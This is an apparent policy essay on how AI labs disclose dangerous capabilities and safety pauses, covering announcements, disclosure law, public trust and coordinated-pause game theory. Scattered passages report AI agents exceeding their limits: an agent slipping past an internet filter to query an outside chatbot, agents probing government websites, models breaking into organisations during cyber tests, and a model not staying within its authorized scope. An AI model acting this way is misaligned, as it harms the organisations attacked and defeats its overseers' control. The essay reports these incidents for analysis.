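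GLM-5.3 appeared at the very start of the period when a match would have been expected based on the usual lag, so the announcement is not needed to explain it. But the announcement could have played a part. Z.ai used the same base model as for GLM-5.2 and improved it with more reinforcement learning, so it did not have to wait for pretraining. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company had specifically trained the model to find flaws by letting it practise on cyber tasks. Four months would have been enough for this training, since GLM-5.3 came only two months after GLM-5.2.

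Z.ai also clearly had Mythos in mind. In June its co-founder Jie Tang told Elon Musk on X that China would have a model to match Mythos before the end of the year, according to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*. In August the company presented GLM-5.3 as a challenge to Anthropic's practice of restricting its best cyber model to a few organisations. These statements are the best evidence that the announcement drew a rival's attention to a specific capability. The evidence is circumstantial, because by June the company could also have been responding to GPT-5.5, to the release of Fable or to customers who wanted better security tools.

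Exclusion may have been another motive. In April, ChinaTalk quoted analysts in China for the consulting firm IDC, who complained that Chinese security companies had no access to Mythos or the flaws it found and would have to develop such technology themselves. Anthropic's list of partners showed them that the capability existed and that others would have it first. Soviet leaders had a similar reason to hurry after Hiroshima.

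Two other Chinese projects are weaker evidence. The security company 360 claimed in June that its Tulongfeng system had matched Mythos by combining AI models with the company's own security data and tools. Its founder, Zhou Hongyi, conceded that Chinese models still had "a 20%-30% gap in base capability", Quartz reported. But 360 was probably working on the idea before it heard of Mythos. Insurance Journal (2026) reported on 24 April that a researcher had reviewed several recent 360 announcements, including one claiming that AI had become the "core engine" of the company's search for flaws. 360 may have taken little more from Anthropic than a famous product to compare itself with.

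In August, ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was reportedly in the early stages of pretraining a model with as many as 10 trillion parameters, which could be close to the size of Mythos. The report came from the Financial Times, and Reuters could not verify it. Unlike GPT-5.5, this project could have begun after the April announcement. But the model's size alone is weak evidence of its purpose, since developers had been building increasingly large models for years and Moonshot's Kimi K3 already had 2.8 trillion parameters.

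Z.ai also copied some of Anthropic's caution. It delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks to test and strengthen the safeguards, and gave selected security partners access first. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at the consultancy Concordia AI in Beijing, told Baptista and Chen that, as far as he knew, no Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. Z.ai described the programme in language similar to that of Anthropic's Project Glasswing, so it probably had Anthropic's example in mind. But two weeks is a short delay, and Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people changed or used the model once the weights were public.

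Tom Uren was more pessimistic even before GLM-5.3 appeared. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026), he argued that freely available models had closed the gap and that nobody could now limit such capabilities to responsible users. His argument overstates what the models available in June could do. In tests that SecureWorld's *Alert* cited, GLM-5.2 was in the same range as Mythos at finding specific flaws, but AISI found it well behind on complete attacks. A lag of several months also helps defenders. Mozilla used Mythos to find and fix 271 flaws in its Firefox browser within weeks of the announcement, and attackers who get a comparable model later cannot use those flaws against anyone who has installed the update.

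### How governments responded

The clearest changes of course after the Mythos announcement came from governments. In April the American government was preparing to give federal agencies a version of the model. ChinaTalk wrote that by the summer, alarm about Mythos had driven the White House to in effect require approval of frontier models before release. The June export restrictions were part of the same shift, and the government lifted them after Anthropic added safeguards. Also in June, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, jointly warned of faster and more sophisticated attacks.

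In August, The Standard's *China fears US uses AI models as weapons* reported that Chinese officials saw AI models as possible weapons and questioned why Anthropic had denied China access for normal purposes. Beijing was preparing countermeasures but had no immediate plans to act against American developers. According to ChinaTalk, Reuters had reported in July that Chinese regulators were considering restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models.

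ChinaTalk's writers disagreed about what Beijing would do once a Chinese company built a model as capable as Mythos. Jordan Schneider, its founder, gave a 65% chance to a restricted release like Project Glasswing. His colleague Irene Zhang thought it most likely, at 45%, that the state would keep the model secret. If she is right, one country's public announcement could lead another to hide its progress, and outsiders would know less about frontier AI than before.

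These responses followed an announcement backed by evidence, including AISI's tests, and they might have followed the release of GPT-5.5 anyway. But OpenAI's release would have given governments no advance notice, because customers got the model the day it was announced. Anthropic's announcement gave governments about two months before a public version of Mythos appeared.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI announced its next dangerous model in two steps. On 7 August 2026, it said it could not rule out that its unreleased model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it confirmed that the model had reached that level.

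Outsiders could look up what Critical meant in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the document that sets out how the company handles dangerous capabilities. Critical is the highest level, and the 2025 version applies it to a model that can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. The announcement was therefore much more specific than a statement that Astra was good at hacking, although it did not reveal how OpenAI had trained the model.

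The August statement was weaker evidence than the September confirmation, because a cautious company might say that it "cannot rule out" a capability its model turns out to lack. Suppose OpenAI would make such a statement with probability 0.9 if Astra had reached the Critical level and 0.3 if it had not. A rival that thought the chance Astra had reached that level was 30% would then raise its estimate to 56%, and the confirmation would raise it much further. For more than three weeks, competitors could not tell whether OpenAI's worry was justified.

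GLM-5.3 came out a week after the August statement, too soon for Z.ai to have trained it in response. A week is long enough to change a release plan, so Z.ai could in principle have delayed the weights because of Astra. But Z.ai borrowed from Project Glasswing, so Anthropic's example is the more likely influence.

A company that gave an existing model more cyber training because of Astra could have finished by October, if it worked as fast as Z.ai did between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. A company that started pretraining a new model in August would have finished pretraining between November 2026 and February 2027, and any later training would have taken more time. But a rival could have matched Astra in those months for other reasons. Rivals had known since April that two companies had models capable of taking over a simulated network, and OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, two days after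 confirming its level. Isolating the effect of the August statement would require knowing when the rival started work and what it had planned before the statement.

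## How secret pauses come out, and what that does to public trust

OpenAI announced its limits on Astra work at about the time it imposed them. Other pauses in 2026 took weeks to become public, and the Wall Street Journal broke the news of one of them. The table lists the main cases in the order they became public.

| What stopped | When it began | When the public learned | Lag | Route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
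| General release of Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | February | 7 April | About two months | Company announcement |
| Internal use of a long-horizon model (OpenAI) | Before 20 July | 20 July, after it ended | Unknown | Company disclosure |
| Internal work on GPT-6 Astra without stricter controls (OpenAI) | About 7 August | 7 August | Little or none | Company announcement |
| Reinforcement learning to prepare models for release (OpenAI) | Probably late July or early August | 18 August | Probably two to four weeks | Company announcement |
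| External cyber evaluations (Anthropic) | 23 July | 31 August | 39 days | Company post |
| Launch of a Muse model (Meta) | Before 15 September | 15 September | Unknown | Chief executive's remark |
| Training, evaluation and tool use of the most capable models (OpenAI) | 20 to 25 September | By 25 September | Five days at most | Company report |
| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra (OpenAI) | Before 28 September | 28 September | Unknown | Wall Street Journal |
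| Pretraining of the next frontier model (Anthropic) | Due to start in November | 26 October | None | Prospectus, then an essay |

The table can include only pauses that have become public. If a company paused in 2026 and has kept the pause secret, the delay before disclosure is still growing, so the usual delay may be longer than these cases suggest.

### What OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic disclosed by September

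On 20 July, OpenAI disclosed that it had halted internal use of a long-horizon model, which works for long periods without supervision. The halt had already ended, so no outsider could respond while it lasted.

OpenAI's training pauses followed an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected the intrusion about a week before OpenAI announced that its own AI was responsible, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Axios reported that OpenAI said on 18 August it had put a two-week pause on the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. The public therefore learned of the first pause roughly when it ended, and of the second ten days before it ended.

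The September pause came out much faster. On 20 September an agent in a training run got past a filter meant to keep it off the internet and sent queries to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, and by 25 September it had said it would also pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it was confident in additional safeguards. Even a prompt announcement can leave the public unsure what went wrong. Press Trust of India attributed the pause to the 20 September incident, while the Associated Press linked it to incidents in the summer, when OpenAI's agents had probed American government websites.

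OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that the company was shelving it. Reuters, summarising the story, wrote that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests. KTVU reported that OpenAI researchers had raised the concerns. The news was more about a failure of control than a new ability, so it probably gave rivals weaker evidence of what is feasible than the Mythos announcement did.

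Meta's delay became public just after Amodei called for the industry to slow down. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, suggested that no general slowdown was necessary and pointed out that Meta had already held back a Muse model over safety and security concerns. If a company reveals its pauses only when they help its case, the public will get too favorable a view of its decisions.

Anthropic disclosed an incident about a month before it disclosed the resulting pause. It halted external cyber evaluations on 23 July. A week later it announced that it had reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had broken into three organisations during such tests. It did not disclose the halt until 31 August, in a post that also described a pause of several weeks in the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning.

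### Anthropic's pretraining delay

Anthropic told the public about its most discussed delay twice. It first did so in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator. A company must file this document, which contains its prospectus, before it sells shares to the public. In the section on risk factors, Anthropic said it had "recently" decided to postpone pretraining its new base model by "more than a month", as quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. A base model is what pretraining produces, before later training turns it into a product.

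Anthropic told investors that it paused training to strengthen safeguards against theft of its model weights and intellectual property, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. It also warned that such pauses could delay revenue and cause it to fall behind competitors.

On 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei wrote in his second essay on pacing that the company had moved pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks* quotes him as saying the delay was "primarily in order to give us time" to protect the weights better and improve the model's alignment with the values its developers intend. He wrote that the decision was not prompted by an incident or by any credible concern that one had occurred, and that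 Anthropic would wait longer if its progress by January was not good enough.

These two accounts very probably describe the same delay. Both concern the pretraining of a new frontier model and the security of its weights, and a six-week delay fits the description "more than a month". A company that planned to start in November could well have decided by late October to wait. Tech Trenches also treats them as one delay, which the company described to investors as a risk before the listing and to everyone else as safety leadership after it.

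Two details leave some room for doubt. NDTV reported that Anthropic had "paused training" for more than a month, which could mean that the first delay was over by 26 October and the move to January was a second delay or an extension. But "recently" choosing to delay fits a wait that was still to come, and *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) mentions only one delay. The reasons also differ, since reports of the filing mention theft but not alignment. Anthropic may have added alignment work after it filed, or left alignment out of a passage about security.

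The second explanation would fit the tone of the filing. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi read the filing closely and found that Anthropic treated alignment mostly as an ordinary business problem and played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He also took it to mean that, apart from allowing embedded evaluators, Anthropic would slow down only if the rest of the industry did too. Five weeks later, Amodei presented the delay as a step the company had taken alone.

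In the essay he described how Anthropic was using the time. It had moved dozens of technical employees to security, alignment, monitoring and safeguards, and was now moving more than 100 others, including some senior team leaders. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reported that the company had found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its own systems. It had also built highly restricted computing clusters for training and running its most sensitive models, and had begun replacing other companies' software with its own. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* noted that smaller-scale research continued. Anthropic had separately delayed the general release of some finished models until it could detect misuse better.

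Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. The Associated Press reported that the shares rose 15.9% that day, to $106.45. The rise is weak evidence of how investors viewed the delay, because funds that track the MSCI share indexes had to buy the stock by the close of trading that day.

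Competitors learned from the prospectus in October that Anthropic's next base model would be late, and from the essay in November they learned the dates. If pretraining takes three to six months, they could work out that it would end between April and July 2027 at the earliest. Neither document revealed a new capability, because the model did not exist yet. Anthropic did reveal to thieves that its protection fell short of its own new standard, but not where the weaknesses were.

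Few people seem to have noticed the pause in the five weeks after it was first disclosed. Risk factors fill 93 of the filing's 335 pages, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) still reported the passage as news on the day the shares began trading, and many outlets presented the delay as new after the essay.

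Coverage of the prospectus could also easily give readers the false impression that Anthropic had hidden incidents until the law forced it to reveal them. The prospectus described tests in which four models had reached real computer systems, and the news agency story that NDTV carried called these failures "previously undisclosed". Anthropic had already announced three break-ins on 30 July and a fourth incident in September, though some details, such as sessions lasting from 10 to 34 hours, may have been new.

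### How the news gets out

A pause is hard to hide from the people who were doing the work. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September, and the reassignments took well over 100 of them off other projects. Colleagues notice when a team leader changes jobs, even if nobody tells them why. Suppose 150 people know the reason for a pause and each has a 0.2% chance per week of telling a reporter, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them talks within six weeks is

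1 − 0.998^(150 × 6) ≈ 84%

If only 10 people know about a pause, the chance that it leaks is about 11%, using illustrative numbers. A company can therefore keep a pause secret more easily if it affects one small team than if it stops a major training run, where hundreds of people may be waiting for the result.

Reporters also get companies to disclose things by asking about them. KTVU reported that on 18 September, after an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal, Google revealed that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May. This case involved break-ins rather than a pause, but it shows how a newspaper's question can lead a company to disclose something it has kept quiet for about four months. Once a reporter asks, the company can usually only confirm the story, deny it or refuse to comment.

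If a pause follows an incident, the victim may disclose the incident before the developer does. Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that it had been broken into, before OpenAI had traced the attack to its own agents. Outside researchers can also expose incidents. In September, Transluce, an AI evaluation lab, reported that AI agents had tried to hack a Canadian government website. It said the tactics resembled those of OpenAI's agents but did not confidently attribute the attempts to OpenAI. Once outsiders know of an incident, they will ask what the developer has stopped.

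Gaps in a company's releases are weaker evidence of a secret pause. Flerov inferred an American bomb project from missing physics papers, and a rival might similarly infer a pause when an expected model doesn't appear. This can expose a pause if the company holds a model back just before release, particularly if its version numbers later skip one. It would not have revealed Anthropic's pretraining delay, because the company released new versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November. A pretraining delay affects releases only months later, when outsiders cannot tell it from ordinary technical trouble.

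Investors heard of Anthropic's delay because the company wanted to sell them shares. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft of its registration statement to the SEC. This confidentiality is temporary. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* explains that a company that goes ahead with the offering must publish the statement and all earlier drafts at least 15 days before it starts presenting it to investors. The contents may reach the press sooner, since Reuters had already seen the confidential version.

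Regulators and evaluators can learn of a pause without making it public, and an evaluator can know about one for weeks without being able to tell anyone. Evaluators from METR worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, when the company had already decided on the delay. On 5 November, METR published its findings on the speed of Anthropic's research, but according to Tech Trenches, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative.

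### What the law requires

No American or European law requires a developer to tell the public about a pause as such. The laws require reports on incidents, released models and risks to investors, and a pause comes out only if it is connected to one of these.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the most detailed American law on frontier models. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model they release. A company that withholds a model from customers doesn't have to publish a report on it, and the company's quarterly summaries on internal use go confidentially to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

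SB 53 also gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the same office, or 24 hours to alert an authority if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Most of the listed incidents involve actual harm, but one covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. OpenAI's incident of 20 September might qualify if the agent deceived the company, though slipping past a filter may not be enough. If it did qualify, OpenAI would have to report the incident to California, but SB 53 would not require it to mention the pause.

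SB 53 lets a developer redact the documents it publishes to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A company probably doesn't break that rule by saying nothing about a pause, but it may if it publicly denies having found a serious danger.

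The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The act's voluntary code of practice sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm, with five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights. The act also requires a company to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross a set threshold of training computation. The Commission may therefore know about a planned training run and later wonder what happened to it, but neither the act nor the code requires the developer to announce that it has postponed the run. Developers that sign the code publish summaries of their safety documents where these help reduce risk, and may leave out commercially sensitive information or anything that would weaken their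 safeguards.

New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, too late for almost every pause in the table. Anthropic's pretraining delay may still be running by then, but a precaution that no incident prompted would not count as a safety incident.

American securities law bases disclosure more on what a reasonable investor would want to know than on danger. A company selling shares must describe the material risks, and investors can sue if the registration statement leaves out something material that it had to include. The company also risks legal trouble if it presents something that has already happened as only a possibility. In 2018 Yahoo's successor company paid $35 million to settle SEC charges over a huge data breach that Yahoo had kept from investors for nearly two years while warning them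 only that breaches might occur. Anthropic would have run a similar risk if it had told investors that security work might delay training when it had already decided to delay it.

A listed company has no general duty to disclose everything important. The Supreme Court confirmed in *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024) that pure silence does not violate the main antifraud rule, though a half-truth can. The form companies use to report sudden events to the SEC has no entry for safety pauses, though it has one for cyberattacks, which companies must report within four business days of deciding that they are material. Nasdaq, where Anthropic's shares trade, is stricter. Except in unusual circumstances, it requires companies to promptly disclose information likely to affect the share price. Amodei has called six weeks "very substantial" in a race, so he would find it hard to argue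 that a similar delay next year was too small to matter.

OpenAI had not listed its shares when it paused in August and September, so the exchange rules did not apply to it. Where securities law does apply, it protects people who buy shares. In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) complains that Anthropic wrote little about the risks to everyone else, and proposes a second prospectus for the public. It could include pauses that matter for safety but are too short or cost too little to interest a shareholder.

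### What late disclosure does to trust

Nobody appears to have tested experimentally how the public reacts when an AI company reveals a pause late. The nearest research is on organisations that disclose bad news about themselves before anyone else does, which psychologists call "stealing thunder". In a 2005 experiment by Laura Arpan and David Roskos-Ewoldsen, participants who read about a company in a crisis found it more credible if it had revealed the problem itself than if another source had. Participants who found the company more credible also tended to think the crisis was less severe.

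By this evidence, OpenAI would have lost more trust over GPT-6.1 Astra than over its September training pause, which it announced itself. But the experiment compared sources of disclosure, not lengths of delay, so it doesn't show how much worse a 39-day delay is than a five-day one. It also measured first impressions of a single event, whereas people who follow AI companies have seen many disclosures and may compare each new one with the one before.

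The benefit can also disappear if the audience sees disclosure as a tactic. In a 2003 study of mock jurors by Lara Dolnik, Trevor Case and Kipling Williams, a lawyer who revealed damaging evidence about his own side did better than one who let the opposing side reveal it, but not when the opposing lawyer pointed out the tactic to the jurors. Critics such as the blog Tech Trenches make a similar point when they note that Anthropic's warnings keep coming close to product launches and fundraising, though the blog concedes that it cannot prove anyone timed them. A reader who accepts the criticism may give the company no credit for speaking first.

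In 2021, Michael Bang Petersen and colleagues tested something closer to a safety warning. In experiments with more than 13,000 Americans and Danes, they compared vague, reassuring messages about a COVID-19 vaccine with open descriptions of its good or bad features. Openness about the bad features made people less willing to take the vaccine but increased their trust in the health authorities. Vague reassurance lowered trust and encouraged conspiracy theories, without making people more willing to take the vaccine. An AI company that openly announces a pause may similarly lose some customers and gain credibility. But the participants were judging public authorities, and they may be less trusting of a business that profits from looking responsible.

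Late disclosure also changes what people can infer from silence. Suppose they think there is a 20% chance that a given developer is pausing something important at any time. If it always announces its pauses at once, its silence reduces that chance to zero. If they discover that it announces only half of them promptly, the chance during a silence is

(0.2 × 0.5) ÷ (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8) ≈ 11%

Once a secret pause comes out, people can no longer take the company's silence as a sign that nothing is wrong. They will also have less trust in what it says about its next pause, even if it announces that one on the first day.

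### The moratorium of 1974

Molecular biologists faced a similar choice when they learned to join DNA from different species. In 1971 Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus caused tumours in rodents, and other scientists, notably Robert Pollack, worried that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer. Berg postponed the experiment. His colleagues knew about the decision, but it bound only his own laboratory. By 1973 others had found easier ways to join DNA, and many more laboratories could do such work.

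In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues announced a public pause in a letter to the journal *Science*. They asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and linking the DNA of animal viruses to DNA that can multiply inside bacteria. The signatories, who included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had helped to invent the new methods, also called for an international meeting. It took place at Asilomar in California in February 1975 with about 140 participants, and journalists attended. The scientists agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules that were stricter for riskier experiments. The American government issued formal guidelines in 1976.

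Berg later wrote that scientists everywhere had observed the moratorium, even though many disliked it. He also credited the public discussion with winning trust, and accounts of Asilomar often say that it helped avert restrictive legislation. Congress considered several bills in the late 1970s and passed none. Other causes may have mattered as much, including lobbying by scientists and growing evidence that the experiments were safer than people had feared.

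Historians are less impressed by how open the process was. In *Molecular Politics* (1994), Susan Wright argued that the scientists had reduced a wide debate to a technical question about laboratory safety, which let them keep control of the decisions. The announcement also left some people outside science dissatisfied. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, imposed its own moratorium on the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT. A board of residents without expertise in the field studied the question for months, then recommended that the work go ahead with additional safeguards. The residents could investigate because they knew that the scientists had been worried.

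Rivals could learn from Berg's letter which experiments scientists considered most dangerous, but they got little technical help from it because the methods were already in print. AI developers keep more of their methods secret and have more to lose commercially. The biologists depended largely on public funding and needed to publish their results, so a laboratory that ignored the moratorium would have struggled to benefit openly from its work. An AI company could keep working through a competitor's pause and sell the model it built. The moratorium is therefore stronger evidence that a public pause can earn trust than it is that rivals will join one.

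### Delay while a weakness is being fixed

Some delay is reasonable even for a company that believes in openness. If Anthropic had discovered an unguarded route to its model weights, an immediate and detailed announcement would have helped thieves more than the public. Security researchers delay for the same reason when they find a flaw in someone else's software. Google's Project Zero normally gives the maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. A company has less reason to hurry if it may stay silent until it feels ready, so the deadline matters.

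This justifies withholding the details of the weakness for longer than the existence of the pause. Under the SEC's rule on cyberattacks, a company must report a material attack but may leave out technical information that would hinder its response. It can postpone the report only if the attorney general finds a substantial risk to national security or public safety. Anthropic did something similar with its pretraining delay when it told investors, before the work was finished, that it was improving its protection against theft. It could probably have disclosed the July halt in external evaluations just as briefly. By 30 July it had already revealed the break-ins, so saying that the tests had stopped would have told an attacker very little.

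## What secrecy costs in coordination and verification

News of a pause can also lead a rival to pause. A developer that keeps its pause secret gives up that chance, and the loss is large if the rival would have been willing to stop.

### Why a rival cannot match a pause it has not heard of

Suppose two developers must each decide whether to pause or to race, meaning to carry on at full speed. The numbers show how good each outcome is for the developer making the choice, counting both profit and danger:

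| | The other pauses | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

Each developer does best if both pause (worth 4), because they avoid the danger and neither falls behind. A developer does worst if it pauses alone (worth 0), because it loses ground while the danger remains. Racing is worth 3 if the other developer pauses and 2 if it races. If a developer thinks the other will pause with probability p, pausing is worth 4p on average and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Pausing is better only if p is above two-thirds.

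A rival that thinks the other developer is 50% likely to pause will race, since racing is worth 2.5 to it and pausing only 2. If the other developer has secretly paused, that developer gets 0 and the rival gets 3. If the developer had announced the pause credibly, the rival would have paused too, since pausing would have been worth 4 to it and racing only 3. Secrecy leaves both of them worse off in this game.

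The result changes if racing alone is worth 5. Racing is then worth 2 + 3p, which is more than the 4p from pausing for any probability p, so the rival races even if it is certain that the other has paused. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and no announcement can solve it. The payoffs have to change, for example through a law that imposes a penalty worth 2 on any developer that races alone.

Smaller changes in the payoffs also move the threshold. If racing alone is worth 3.5, the rival must be 80% sure of the other's pause before it joins. If instead pausing alone is worth 1 rather than 0, 50% is enough. Rivals should therefore find a short pause that sacrifices little easier to match than a long one, although it also achieves less.

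People in the field disagree about whether AI companies face a prisoner's dilemma. *The Pacing of the Frontier*, a post by Mowshowitz in the thezvi newsletter, quotes the policy analyst Samuel Hammond, who wrote that the leading American companies feel locked into one with each other and, to a lesser extent, with China. It also quotes Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, who disagrees. He thinks the situation is so dangerous that no frontier company should rationally be working on capabilities, and that each one that stops makes stopping easier for the others. On his view, the outcome in the table where both developers race would be worth less than 0. A developer should then pause whatever its rival does, and an announcement is useful mainly for informing the rival how bad the danger is. Irving added that his conclusion depends on the level of danger. Mowshowitz disagreed with it, but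 less confidently than he had two weeks earlier.

Announcing a pause can change a rival's payoffs. If the rival learns from the announcement that a valuable capability is within reach, its payoff from racing alone may rise from 3 to 5. Assurance that the leader has stopped then no longer helps. A developer that attributes its pause to a failure of control, as OpenAI did in September, should tempt rivals less than one that describes how powerful its model is.

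### Why common knowledge matters

Private knowledge of a rival's intentions may not be enough for two developers to pause together. Suppose each is willing to stop if the other does, and each hears of the other's willingness from a regulator. The first developer still does not know whether the second has heard that the first is willing. If the second has not, it will expect the first to race, and will race itself. A message confirming receipt leaves a similar doubt, because its sender cannot be sure that it arrived.

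*The Electronic Mail Game* (1989), by the economist Ariel Rubinstein, shows how serious this can be. Two players exchange automatic confirmations, each with a small chance of getting lost. Perfectly rational players never take the risky joint action, however many confirmations get through. Real people are less strict, but Kyle Thomas and colleagues found a similar tendency in experiments published in 2014. Participants were much more willing to risk cooperating when they heard the relevant news over a loudspeaker than when each received it privately.

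A public announcement creates common knowledge, a fact that everyone knows and that everyone knows the others know. It also reaches the rival's directors, investors and staff. If the pause were secret, an executive who wanted to match it would have to explain to them why the company should stop while, as far as they knew, its competitor was still working.

Common knowledge matters more as the number of developers grows. If a joint pause fails when any one of four rivals races, and each is 90% likely to pause, the chance that all four pause is only 66%. That is just below the two-thirds threshold, even though each rival is probably willing to pause.

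### Coordinated pausing and antitrust law

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a way to organise such a joint pause in 2023. The legal-affairs site Lawfare describes how it would work:

1. Developers test their frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses further work on it.
3. The other developers receive notice and pause work on similar models.
4. Developers investigate the capability and reduce the danger.
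5. Work resumes once the models meet safety thresholds defined in advance.

If the pause were secret, the scheme would stop at step 2. The notice also has to be fairly specific, or other developers could not tell which of their own models count as similar. It would therefore give the companies best able to build the capability strong evidence that it is feasible. This does limited harm, because those companies have agreed to stop. But a developer outside the scheme that hears of the notice gets the same information without having agreed to stop.

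American competition law is another obstacle. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. According to Lawfare, courts weigh the benefits of most agreements against their harms, but treat some kinds, such as price fixing, as illegal whatever their benefits. A coordinated pause is an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products. If a court saw it as an agreement to restrict output, the companies could not defend it by citing its safety benefits.

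Companies have found it easier to share information than to agree on a halt. In April 2026, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* reported that the three companies were sharing information through the Frontier Model Forum to detect attempts to copy their models. In a 2014 statement, American antitrust agencies took a favourable view of sharing technical information about cyber threats, but Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* warns that this statement does not necessarily cover coordination on capabilities, release dates or the pace of development. A company could probably warn its peers about a flaw its model had exploited, but the statement offers much less legal reassurance if they then agree to stop training.

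In his September essay, Amodei asked for a narrow antitrust waiver so that competitors could hold certain safety conversations. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed versions of his proposal within hours. But Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption together. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* also reported that OpenAI's chief lobbyist saw no need for a waiver just to talk about safety, which the company had been doing with Anthropic and Google for several weeks. Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, likewise thought existing law was sufficient and offered to meet with any frontier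 developer that had a concern.

Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reported that by 7 October AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption to allow a coordinated slowdown. The law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* concluded that existing safe harbours, including a statute on joint research, would only partly protect such agreements. Hammond suggested using section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements and give participants a defence against antitrust claims. In mid-November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) was still asking its contributors about special protection. No group of frontier developers appears to have adopted anything like Alaga and Schuett's scheme.

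Legal doubt can prevent cooperation even when no one sues. The International Center for Law & Economics argues that most of the harm comes from companies narrowing, delaying or abandoning collaborations because they do not know how the authorities will react.

A public pause avoids part of the antitrust problem. The US Supreme Court held in 2007 that parallel conduct by competitors does not by itself establish a conspiracy. If one developer announces a pause and another independently decides to match it, they have a much better defence than if their executives had arranged it privately. Secrecy removes this option because developers have to talk to each other to coordinate without an announcement.

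The protection has limits. In 2006 the FTC settled a case against Valassis, a printer of newspaper coupons, after its chief executive used a public call with analysts to invite his main competitor to end a price war. A developer's public offer to pause if its rivals do is closer to such an invitation than an unconditional pause is. Safety would be a better justification than higher prices, but no court seems to have ruled on a case like this.

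### Whether the announcement was marketing

A rival will match an announced pause only if it believes the announcement. Tech Trenches objected that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original November date for pretraining or would see the day it started. Anthropic alone would also decide when its security and alignment work was good enough. The blog still believed that Anthropic had moved something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

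The objection may be slightly overstated, because METR's evaluators worked inside the company until late October and could have seen the schedule. But their published findings covered the speed of Anthropic's research, which does not help a rival find out whether a particular training run has started.

Critics also regard such announcements as marketing. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to get regulation that suited it. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, made a similar complaint about Amodei's request for a waiver. The blog Tech Trenches criticised both the timing of Anthropic's warnings and its choice of what to delay. Products that brought in revenue, such as Claude Opus 5.5, had arrived on time, and only a training run that customers could not see had slipped. The blog added that a company that had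 just raised $81 billion could afford the testing and waiting that Amodei wanted the law to require, while a smaller competitor might not.

Albergotti (2025), a writer outside the company, judged in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* that Amodei and his co-founder Jack Clark were not faking their fears. He saw a real disagreement about the technology.

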